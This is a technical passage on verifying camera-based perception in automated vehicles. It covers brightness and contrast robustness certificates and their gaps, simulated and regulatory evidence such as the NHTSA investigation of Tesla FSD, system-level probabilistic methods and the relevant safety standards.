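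The network under test now helps to define its own test. Hanspal and Lomuscio argue that this does no harm when the network's first half discards a variation. If pictures at noon and at dusk produce the same features, they also get the same label, and the stability is real. Hanspal and Lomuscio don't claim that the region of codes contains every variation it should. To measure this, they propose encoding pictures with known intermediate amounts of a change and calculating how far the codes lie from the certified region. For light, one could photograph a sign every few minutes through an evening and check the codes of those pictures.

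They also consider their method most useful for changes that are hard to define mathematically. Brightness, contrast and gamma changes have simple formulas, so using a generator for them adds a source of error without adding realism. A learned or rendered set is easier to justify for headlights, fog and cast shadows, which those formulas do not cover at all.

### Checking the source of the pictures

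The proof's dependence on a renderer or generator is a limitation, but proofs over formulas have a similar one. A proof over a·x + b holds on the road only as far as the camera follows that formula. Still, anyone can read a formula and see what it leaves out. This is harder with a generator, which has millions of learned weights, or a game engine, which is a large program written to look good on a screen.

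Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their guarantee depends on the generator. They suggest inspecting the generated pictures and the counterexamples, since a counterexample reveals either a weakness of the classifier or a flaw in the generator. This works less well for successful proofs, which produce no picture. A generator that leaves out difficult cases leads to more proofs and fewer counterexamples, so its flaw is less likely to be noticed.

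Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, give learned sets some theoretical support by showing that a well-trained generator of this type comes close to the real altered pictures with high probability. Wu and colleagues note that the conditions for this result may not hold in practice. The result also measures closeness by pixel distance, and the fog formula was close by that measure too.

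Wong and Kolter also used real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lightings. Their generator reproduced the lighting changes with an average error of 0.006. They then trained a network to label the materials in each scene, such as wood or metal. Training it on attacks that searched the learned set for the worst lighting raised its accuracy under such attacks from 27.1% to 35.4%.

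For driving, somebody would have to collect such photographs on roads. Wu and colleagues expect that recording the same street at different times of day would be expensive, though perhaps worth it where safety is at stake. A fixed camera beside a road could collect some of the photographs, because its position doesn't change between noon and dusk. Even a few hundred such pairs would be enough to test a renderer directly, by running the driving network on the photographs and on renders of the same places and comparing its outputs.

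## Failures that a photometric certificate leaves possible

People who disagree about photometric certificates mostly accept the same mathematics, but they disagree first about how many of the signs that cars misread on real roads would fall inside a certified set. Certificates address much of the problem if uniform changes of brightness and contrast cause half of those errors, but an engineer should probably work on something else if they cause only one in fifty. Counting these errors would require a carmaker's recordings, and academic researchers mostly work with public datasets and simulators.

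In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) warn that formal verification can express only a few kinds of change, mostly independent changes to pixels, and that good results on those few can create a false sense of security. Verifiers can now handle brightness and contrast directly, so the point about pixels is out of date, but the warning about an incomplete list of changes still applies.

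Two traffic sign classifiers were tested on GTSRB, but their robustness was not formally proved. One, based on a large network already trained on ImageNet, has 99.0% accuracy, and a smaller one has 97.4%. Each classifier's robustness score is the share of correctly classified images for which the test found no alteration that changes the label. Because a test can miss failures, this score may be too high.

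### Signs misread from the start

At these accuracies, the larger network misreads about 126 of the 12,630 test images and the smaller one about 328. If one of those images shows a "70" that the network reads as "20", a certificate covering a wider brightness range can't correct the error, but more training images of similar signs might.

Summary figures can hide these cases. Both networks scored at least 93.9% for brightness changes, but the score excludes images that the network misread. If the smaller network scored 93.9%, it would be both correct and robust on 91.5% of all test images.

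### Signs that were never in the test set

A car that meets a faded stop sign at a new junction has no certificate for that image. The certificates from the test set are only statistical evidence about such cases, and that evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests. The GTSRB test set has 30 images from each drive past a sign, so it covers only about 421 drives, and images from the same drive tend to succeed or fail together. If 95% of the images have certificates, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points when every image is treated as independent, but 1.1 points when each drive is counted as one independent case.

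Even if all 421 signs had certificates, the failure rate among similar signs could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent signs with no failures. More images lower the limit, but only for roads, cameras and weather like those in the sample.

The car could instead run the verifier on each new picture. The brightness proofs in the Airbus study took more than a minute each, so this would need much faster tools or a much smaller network. This approach would also leave the first gap open.

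### Light outside the certified range

When a car leaves a tunnel, the camera's exposure may still be set for the dark during the first few pictures, so a speed limit sign at the exit comes out far too bright. A certificate for gains between 0.8 and 1.2 covers only part of this brightening. The gain applies to finished pictures, which have gone through a gamma curve. If that curve raises the light to the power 1/2.2, a gain of 1.2 corresponds to 1.2^2.2 ≈ 1.49, or 49% more light, and a gain of 0.8 to 39% less. Doubling the light takes a gain of 1.37, which is outside the certified range.

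Certifying a wider set of lighting changes closes this gap if the network is stable over that set. In the Airbus study, the network was not stable over the widest contrast range for most images. Developers of such a network would have to retrain it or improve the camera's exposure control.

The certified range needs to cover only the error left after exposure control, which removes most of the difference in brightness between noon and dusk. An engineer could measure this error on the road by recording how far each picture's exposure is from the ideal and how long the camera takes to recover, and then choose the range accordingly.

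### Shadow edges and headlights

The shadow of a lamp post may darken the "8" of an "80" and leave the "0" in full sun. No single gain and shift can do this. The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows how such uneven lighting can change a certified label. Its margin is x₁ − 2·x₂ + 0.2, and its label for the picture (0.7, 0.3) is certified for gains from 0.8 to 1.2 and shifts of up to 0.1. Within those ranges, the second pixel can brighten by as much as 0.16. If a headlight brightens that pixel by the same 0.16 but leaves the first one unchanged, the margin is 0.7 − 0.92 + 0.2 = −0.02 and the label changes.

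Berghoff and colleagues found the same weakness in real networks. They compared ordinary brightness changes with "adaptive" ones, which brighten some parts of the picture and darken others, as happens when surfaces reflect light differently. Both classifiers they tested were much less robust to the adaptive changes.

A different perturbation set would help here, but more images with the old one wouldn't. For a shadow with a fixed edge, each pixel value x on the dark side becomes g·x and the others stay the same. This is linear in g, so an extra first layer with g as its only input can represent it. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a vertical edge has 31 possible positions and either side can be dark, so covering them all takes 62 small proofs. Straight edges at any angle can divide the 32 × 32 pixels in at most about a million ways, counting which side is dark. Proving that many cases for one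 picture is a lot of work, but it could be feasible if each proof takes a fraction of a second. Dappled shade from a tree has far too many patterns to list, so testing a random sample of them is probably the best available check.

Headlights on a reflective sign are even harder to model, because they light up the sign's face while everything around it stays dark. A set built from rendered or photographed night images suits this case better.

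### Glare and saturation

Low sun behind or beside a sign can make part of the scene brighter than the sensor can record. The usual formula clips the finished picture, but a real sensor saturates before the image processor adjusts the result, so the formula can produce a different picture from the camera's.

If glare saturates two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.8 and 0.9, and the processor then darkens the picture, both may reach the classifier as 0.85. Unless the gain a is zero, the formula min(max(a·x + b, 0), 1) gives two different pixels the same value only if that value is 0 or 1. The flattened picture is therefore outside the certified set for any range of positive gains.

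The repair is cheap. Let c be the value at which saturated pixels arrive, and let z = a·x + b be the value a pixel would have had without saturation. Then

x' = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − c)

is the earlier clipping formula with an upper limit of c instead of 1. If c is a third input, which might range from 0.7 to 1, the set includes pictures that the processor darkened after saturation, at no cost in extra neurons. It is still a simplification. The three colour channels can saturate separately, for example, and lens flare adds patches of light that no common shift describes.

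No perturbation set can restore detail that the sensor never recorded. If glare has turned both the digits and the background of a speed limit sign white, the vehicle needs a map or another picture, taken with a shorter exposure or from a different angle. Berghoff and colleagues traced failures of the smaller network partly to direct sunlight and very low brightness, and suggest adding pictures taken in those conditions to the training set. This should help with signs that are hard to read, but not with signs whose digits are missing from the picture.

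### Noise, blur and dirt

At dusk, a camera needs a longer exposure or more amplification, so a dark picture of a sign also tends to be blurred or noisy. Separate certificates for brightness and blur don't cover images that are both dark and blurred.

Berghoff and colleagues tested a network on movement and scaling, separately and together. It scored 94.7% when the sign could shift position, 93.0% when its size could change, and 85.5% when both could happen. At most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the images failed either separate test, but 14.5% failed the combined one, so at least 2.2% passed both separate tests and failed only when the changes were combined. Most of the other pairs of changes they tried also lowered the score.

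For blur, a wider set is practical. Let x be a pixel in the sharp picture and y the same pixel in a fully blurred one. Blending the two with a share s and then changing brightness and contrast gives

x' = a·x + a·s·(y − x) + b.

Replacing the product a·s with a single variable u makes the formula linear in a, u and b, so a verifier that handles only linear operations needs just these three inputs. The proof is then no harder than other proofs with three unknowns, but blends only approximate the blur of a moving camera.

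Noise is much harder to certify because each pixel's noise is a separate unknown. In the Airbus study, few images stayed provably stable when noise and brightness varied together.

Dirt on the lens resembles a shadow with an irregular outline. A proof can cover a particular smear of mud at any thickness, but not every shape the mud might take. Cleaning the lens or detecting dirt on it would probably prevent more errors than further proofs would.

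### Signs that nobody can read

If fog or glare removes nearly all contrast from a "30" sign, a person sees a pale disc and can't tell which number it shows. A classifier that still answers "30" passes the stability test, even though nothing in the picture supports its answer anymore. Certifying a wider set of photometric changes makes this problem worse.

If the perturbation sets of two differently labelled signs share a picture, at least one of the sets is too wide, and this can be checked without asking anybody to look at pictures. For example, a shift of b = 1 turns both a "30" and an "80" entirely white. The network must give both white pictures the same label, so if both sets allow that shift, at most one of the signs can have a certificate for its correct label.

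This catches only the extreme cases, because people stop being able to read signs long before pictures of different signs become identical. Showing people altered pictures and recording where they stop reading the signs correctly would give a better limit. The limit would differ between signs, because a stop sign keeps its octagonal outline after the letters have gone, while a speed limit sign depends entirely on its digits.

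To handle pictures beyond that limit, the network should have an "unreadable" class, and the property to prove should depend on how much the picture is altered. For moderately altered pictures, the label must be "30". In a transition zone, the label may be either "30" or "unreadable", and for blank pictures it must be "unreadable". A verifier can check the transition zone by proving that the higher of the two permitted scores exceeds every other score. The planner then has to handle unread signs, which is a different problem from handling misread ones.

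### Stop signs in simulated weather

All these gaps concern what happens after the vehicle has found the sign and cropped it from the image. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the earlier step, detection. In the simulator CARLA, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph while five object detectors look for the sign. The researchers average the detectors' confidence, counting anything below 0.20 as zero. The average must reach 0.75 while the car can still stop comfortably.

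They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48.29 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and f = 0.75 for dry asphalt, this gives 25.84 m. The experiments use a limit of 25.55 m.

The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. A second set of 1,056 runs used harsher weather and more obstacles. A significant portion of these runs met the criterion. The researchers describe several that didn't, shown here with the unobstructed run in good weather for comparison.

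| Weather and light | Obstacle or alteration | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, high sun | None | Above 0.75 | Before the limit |
| Clear, lower sun | Parked ambulance | About 0 | Just under 13.55 m |
| Night, heavy rain | Parked ambulance | Negligible | About 12.55 m |
| Day, some cloud, heavy rain | Parked ambulance | About 0.05 | 11–12 m |
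| Night, cloud, rain and fog | Parked ambulance | Negligible | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, full cloud and rain, 57% fog | Tree | About 0.70 | 19.55 m briefly, then for good at about 8 m |

At 13.55 m, the car is about one second from the sign. But in good weather the ambulance alone already delayed recognition to that distance, and rain, fog and darkness delayed it by only another metre or two. These runs are therefore better evidence about obstruction than about light. One of the detectors, YOLOv8, gives clearer evidence about fog, because its confidence fell steadily as fog density rose from 0% to 67%, even with nothing in front of the sign. Its results also varied most in dense fog with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that fog and low sun matter more than the other weather settings.

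The criterion is strict about missed detections: if four detectors report 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the run fails. It is lenient about heavy rain, because the limit stays at 25.55 m even though, by the researchers' own formula, the car would need about 51 m to stop on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The detectors had only general training on everyday photographs, so a carmaker's own system would probably do better. A limited set of drives with a real vehicle showed degradation in line with the simulations.

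A certificate for a cropped sign doesn't cover whether the detector finds the sign in time. If the detector finds it only 12 m before the junction, the car will stop too late even if the classifier is stable. Covering this case requires a proof about the detector, like the ones for the reduced YOLO network, applied to images taken from the distance at which the car must begin to brake.

### The investigation of Tesla's system

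Failures in poor visibility also occur on public roads. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Full Self-Driving, a Tesla driver assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road and requires constant driver supervision. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

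NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, gives the agency's findings so far. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

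The investigation was still open in October 2026. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla 24 questions, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, treats the investigation as under way. NHTSA has not yet concluded that FSD has a defect, and its letter to Tesla refers to an alleged defect.

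The nine crashes show that glare, fog and airborne dust are a hazard for a camera-based system in ordinary use, but they don't test any certificate. NHTSA's documents mention no formal proof about FSD's networks, and the failures they describe involve other vehicles and late warnings, not sign classification. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance driven in similar conditions.

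NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear by itself, and a footnote explains that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The definition therefore excludes a uniform change of brightness that the camera corrects. The investigation concentrates on glare, fog and dust, for which a proof over a single gain and shift is least useful. NHTSA also asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A brightness certificate would not supply those distances.

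### What a narrow proof is still good for

A certificate can be useful despite all of these gaps, as long as developers claim no more than they proved. Engineers routinely rule out one cause of failure at a time, and a pressure test for brake lines is useful even though it doesn't check the tyres. Once a sign image has a certificate for brightness shifts, developers can turn to shadows or blur. However, the certificate doesn't show how much brightness shifts contributed to failures in the first place.

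Failed proofs can also point to weak images, because each counterexample gives developers a specific picture and setting to examine. Berghoff and colleagues sorted their test failures in much the same way and found that direct sunlight was a common factor. Weak images can therefore reveal a problem, such as glare, that the formula for brightness doesn't describe. Ordinary tests found those failures, so this benefit doesn't depend on a proof, but a proof adds certainty about the images that pass.

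Verifiers could also help estimate how much risk lies inside the set. A car usually takes many pictures of a sign as it drives past. If it reads the sign correctly in one picture and misreads it in the next, an engineer can align the two and look for a gain and shift that turn the first into the second. If a gain and shift within the certified range give a close match, the first picture would have failed verification. A poor match suggests a shadow, glare, blur or something else outside the set. This analysis can run offline, where a proof that takes a minute is fast enough, and a few hundred misread signs would give a usable estimate.

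## Assurance for the whole vehicle instead of the single image

A car travelling at 50 km/h and taking 30 images a second moves 0.46 m between images. If its detector misses a stopped vehicle in one image and finds it in the next, braking starts half a metre late. If it misses the vehicle for a full second, braking starts 14 m late. Over an hour of driving, thirty misses in a row give the same accuracy per image as thirty scattered misses, but they are far more likely to cause a crash.

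For this reason, many researchers want guarantees about the vehicle's behaviour over time. In their view, a certificate for a single image can be both too strict and too weak. It can fail on a sign that is still 100 m away, although the car will take many more images before it has to act. It can also hold for every image while small errors add up. In the steering study, a deviation of less than one degree was enough to carry the car out of its lane if it persisted.

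A direct proof about the vehicle would require modelling the scene, the camera and the whole network at every step of a drive. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that avoid this. Several replace perception with a much simpler description of its errors, then apply older verification methods to the rest of the vehicle.

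### A table of errors in place of the camera and network

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) build a separate description for each light condition. Their main example is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. The network has 24 layers, but its size doesn't matter because the method only requires running it.

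The researchers first divide the possible situations into 16 states. Five bands of sideways position and three of heading give 15 of these, and the last is an error state for an aircraft more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. Once the model enters the error state, it stays there.

They then run TaxiNet on labelled pictures from each state and count how often it gives each output. For an aircraft in the middle band and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet was correct on 964 bright pictures and put the heading in the band to one side on 44. On dark pictures, it was correct on 499 and made the same heading error on 621. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives α(s, y), the probability that TaxiNet outputs y when the true state is s.

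The controller g turns each report into a steering command, and the dynamics f turn the present state and the command into the next state. The probability of moving from state s to state s' is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all reports that lead there:

P(s, s') = Σ α(s, y), over all reports y with f(s, g(y)) = s'.

The problem no longer involves perception, only a 16 × 16 matrix of probabilities. The 20th power of this matrix gives the outcome of 20 steps.

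A stretch of fixed length in one light condition is called a scenario. The researchers summarise each scenario by a matrix A, which holds the probabilities of ending in each safe state, and a list b, which holds the probability of an error from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row have the error probabilities

b₁ + A₁·b₂,

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Suppose a scenario that starts in state 1 ends there with probability 0.6, in state 2 with probability 0.2 and in an error with probability 0.2, and that the error probability from state 2 is 0.1. Running it twice from state 1 then gives 0.2 + 0.6·0.2 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.34. This is what makes the method compositional: the summaries, which took about 80 seconds to compute for TaxiNet, can be joined in any order without repeating the work.

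### TaxiNet in bright and dark light

TaxiNet puts the heading in the correct band for 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. The table gives the resulting worst-case probabilities that the aircraft reaches the error state in two scenarios of 20 steps each.

| Light | Starts straight on the centreline | Starts within 4.8 m of it | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
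| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

Each starting condition only has to hold with a probability of 90%. In the remaining 10%, the aircraft may start in the worst possible state. This allowance contributes at least 0.0215 of the 0.030, because some starting state must have an error probability of at least 0.215 in bright light. An aircraft that is certain to start straight on the centreline therefore has an error probability of at most about 1% in bright light. The same calculation gives at least 50% in the dark.

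The bright result strongly supports the system-level view. If wrong heading readings were independent and equally likely everywhere, an aircraft would have only a 2.6% chance of completing 40 steps without one. Almost every run would contain a wrong reading, but at most about one run in a hundred would end in an error, because the next correct reading usually brings the aircraft back. A test that required a correct reading for every image would reject a system that nearly always stays on the taxiway.

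The pooled row comes from combining the bright and dark pictures into one table of errors, as earlier work did. It overstates the danger in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark. In the pooled model, the light also changes at random from one step to the next, which breaks up the long runs of dark pictures that account for most of the danger.

If nobody knows in advance how the light will change, Watson and colleagues use a more general rule. They look for a condition on the starting state that still holds after every scenario that doesn't end in an error. If each scenario that starts under this condition fails with probability at most ε, a sequence of k scenarios fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone they prove this with ε = 0.01, so the probability of failure over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark they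 need ε = 0.306, and the limit is already 84% after five scenarios. This limit is correct but not tight, and at 84% it is of little use.

The researchers advise treating their high error probabilities with caution because the models are coarse. The states are wide, and the method assumes that every aircraft within a state has the same chances of each report. It also draws each report independently of the last one. If a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of pictures and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. If low sun causes the misses, they cluster, and a run of ten may be common. A model of this kind can therefore understate the probability of the runs of errors it is meant to assess.

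Image certificates could help fill in such a table. Suppose 90% of the bright pictures for some state have a certificate for a range of dimming. Then at most 10% of the answers can change when the light dims within that range, so each probability in that row can move by at most 0.10. A developer could use this to limit how far the probabilities change at dusk without collecting a dataset at dusk, but the limit holds only to the extent that real dusk follows the certified formula.

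### Emergency braking with uncertain counts

Watson and colleagues treat the entries in the TaxiNet tables as exact, although they are estimates from finite samples. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each estimate with an interval. They study a car in the CARLA simulator that uses the object detector YOLO11 to detect a stationary obstacle and brakes automatically for it.

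The researchers divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. With ten bins, each interval would need 99.5% confidence for all of them to be right with 95% confidence. The researchers then widen the intervals because detection may be better at the near edge of a bin than at the far edge. They estimate this difference from a smooth curve fitted to all the data. Wider bins contain more images, which narrows the Clopper–Pearson intervals, but they need a larger allowance for changes in detection probability within the bin.

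The researchers tested the result against 500 simulated approaches that started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car crashed in 330 of them. At every bin width they tried, the range their model gave for the probability of a safe stop contained the measured value, while the range from a model with point estimates never did. The method is meant to estimate that probability accurately, so the frequent crashes don't count against it.

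The theorem assumes that the fitted curve captures how much detection can vary within a bin. The interval formula also treats the 181,000 pictures used to compute the intervals as independent, although they came from only 500 drives, about 360 from each. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger, as with the traffic sign images from repeated drives past the same sign.

### Perception contracts

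A perception contract specifies, without using probabilities, a set M(s) of reports that perception may give for each true state s. For example, a contract might allow a lane detector to be wrong by up to 0.1 m on a straight road and up to 0.3 m on a tight bend. Mitra and colleagues describe two conditions. Conformance requires that the network's report always lies in M(s), in every environment considered. Correctness requires that the vehicle stays safe whichever report from M(s) the controller receives.

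An engineer can prove correctness with standard tools, because the network is no longer part of the problem. Conformance is the weak point because it relates the picture to the true state of the world, and no formula defines that relation. Developers therefore check conformance on data, and Mitra and colleagues say that network verification cannot prove it. A certificate can still supply part of the evidence by showing that if a report conforms for one picture, it also conforms for all the brighter and darker versions in a stated set.

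Developers can also use contracts to find the conditions under which a system may operate. They start with a wide range and try to find a contract that meets both requirements. If they fail, they shrink the range and try again. In one study of automated landing that Mitra and colleagues describe, this procedure found ranges of ambient light and sun angle that were safe for landing. An operational design domain needs limits like these, which a list of certified images doesn't supply.

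The car's true state s is unknown during a drive, so the car can't look up M(s). In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead invert the contract to compute the set of true states that could have produced the network's report, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If perception reports a gap of 20 m and the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 23 m, the car brakes as if the gap were 14 m.

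The test used simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car stayed safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the travel time on average.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state lay outside the computed set at some point, so conformance failed and the guarantee didn't apply. The researchers had learned the sets from about 5,000 examples, and on scenarios outside the training data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The failures also depended on the controller. The correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. The camera and networks were the same throughout, so these differences are further evidence that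 perception accuracy alone isn't enough to determine whether the vehicle is safe.

### Conformal bounds on the error

Conformal prediction, the method behind the earlier guarantee for typical light settings, can also set the size of the allowed error. A tester records complete drives and notes the largest perception error in each. With 1,500 drives, the largest error in a new drive will be no greater than the 1,426th-smallest of these errors with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee assumes that the new drive is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order in which the drives occurred carries no information.

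The tester then uses this error limit in a reachability analysis, which computes a set of states that the vehicle cannot leave while the error stays within the limit. The calculation resembles bound propagation, but it carries the bounds through time as well as through a network. If the set never includes an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the whole drive with at least 95% probability.

When perception is good in some places and poor in others, a single error limit is looser than necessary where perception is good. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions, gives each its own limit, and shares the permitted 5% among them. The paper tests this on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb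 a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a blurred picture.

With seven regions, the computed sets had a total width of 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method that varied the limit over time. Perception errors stayed within the new limits in 95.2% of the test drives. The new method took 256 hours of computing time, compared with 48 for the earlier one. With only two or three regions, it did worse than the best earlier version, so the benefit depends on dividing the states finely enough.

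The researchers trained the network on sharp pictures, so they present the blur as a shift in conditions. But they set the limits using drives with the same blur as the test drives. The result therefore shows that the method can handle a network working outside its training conditions, but not that limits recorded in one kind of light hold in another.

A 95% guarantee also allows one drive in twenty to exceed its limits. For a failure probability of one in a million, the simple method needs at least 999,999 recorded drives to give any limit.

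### When the light is different from the data

System-level guarantees cover more than an image certificate does, but they are usually less certain. They are based on images or drives from particular conditions and offer little assurance about other conditions.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how well a guarantee still holds when conditions change. They build a model of one environment with intervals for the error probabilities, and prove a minimum probability of success. They then collect labelled data in a new environment and calculate the probability that the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals. The result combines a confidence level with a minimum success probability, for example "with 70% confidence, the success probability is at least 58%".

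In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The model guaranteed at least a 58.4% chance of success. In four repeats of the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, always below the guaranteed minimum. The confidence fell to zero in all ten, correctly indicating that the guarantee no longer held.

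These were large shifts. The researchers left out smaller ones because they could not be sure whether the model still applied, and a gradual loss of light at dusk would probably fall in that range. Their confidence figure is also the median over all states, so the figure could be worse for nearly half of them. A vehicle that performs well in most places and badly at tunnel exits might still get a good score. The check also needs data from the new conditions with known true states, and a car doesn't have that data when it first encounters those conditions.

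### Cameras with lidar

Most automated vehicles carry sensors besides cameras. A lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so a camera's exposure error doesn't affect it. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) extends randomized smoothing to detectors that combine camera and lidar data. It adds a different amount of noise to each kind of data because their scales differ. It certifies whether the system still detects an object and how well the predicted box overlaps the true one.

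They report that certification for the combined systems is "at most 48.39% higher" than for systems with one kind of sensor. This is the largest advantage in their comparison, not the average, and it doesn't mean that fusion prevents 48.39% of errors. They tested changes such as rotation and shifting in CARLA, and give no figure for brightness or contrast.

A second sensor reduces the need for a camera certificate more in some tasks than in others. Lidar probably reduces it for detecting a parked lorry in low sun, provided lidar alone can trigger braking. It helps much less with speed limits, because it is poorly suited to reading printed digits. A map is a better second source there, except at temporary signs.

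A second sensor also adds less protection when both sensors fail for the same reason. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss an obstacle 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it once in 10,000 cases. If dense fog blinds both in 0.5% of cases, the combined rate is at least 0.5%, or 50 times the independent rate. Fog and airborne dust, which feature in the NHTSA investigation, can affect lidar too. Lidar compensates best for uniform changes in brightness, which camera certificates also cover best.

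### What the standards ask for

Three documents are especially relevant to learned perception in cars. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses harm that occurs when nothing has broken but a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to identify these weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun. They test known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

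ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification (PAS) for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS faster than a full standard. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must derive requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's safety requirements, manage the datasets, argue from evidence that the component meets its requirements, and keep checking it after release.

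UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is organised around the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists the subjects the argument must cover and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. It also calls for independent assessment, and for measurements during operation that show whether the argument still holds.

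None of the three requires a formal proof about a neural network or accepts one as sufficient. A photometric certificate would support a lower-level claim in the safety argument. Under ISO 21448, exposure error is a condition that could trigger a misreading, and the certificate is evidence that errors within a stated range don't cause particular signs to be misread. Under ISO/PAS 8800, it can support a robustness requirement for the sign classifier. Under UL 4600, an assessor would also want to know why the range is the right one and how anyone would notice if it weren't.

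### UN and EU rules

Standards are mostly voluntary, while vehicle regulations determine which vehicles may be sold. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must document their safety concept and safety management, and the system must pass tests on tracks and roads. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only vehicles built in small series.

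The UN forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on broader rules for automated driving systems of all kinds. The plan centres on a safety case and monitoring in service, much as UL 4600 does. Such rules take effect country by country, so approval in one place doesn't guarantee approval elsewhere. The EU's AI Act adds little directly, because it leaves cars to the existing law on vehicle approval, but the Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under that law.

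Neither Regulation No. 157 nor the EU regulation requires a certificate of local robustness. Both assess how the vehicle behaves in traffic, in line with the system-level view. A manufacturer can submit a certificate as supporting evidence, but the vehicle still has to pass the tests.

### From a claim to a monitor

All these arguments prove something about a model, and the result applies to the real vehicle only if certain assumptions hold. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) describe this step in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, for which they collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often specified too loosely, and that those about neural networks were rarely stated at all.

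A short argument about speed limit signs in daylight could begin with the claim that a wrong exposure will not make the car accept a wrong speed limit. The evidence is a set of certificates. Suppose for 95% of an independent sample of signs, the classifier reads the sign correctly and provably keeps that label for all gains from 0.8 to 1.2 and all shifts from −0.1 to 0.1, including the effect of clipping.

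The central assumption is that the exposure error stays within those ranges when the car reads a sign on the road. The argument also depends on the car running the network that the engineers verified, with rounding accounted for, and on the signs along its route resembling the sample. Engineers can check the software version before the car leaves the factory, but the exposure has to be checked during the drive.

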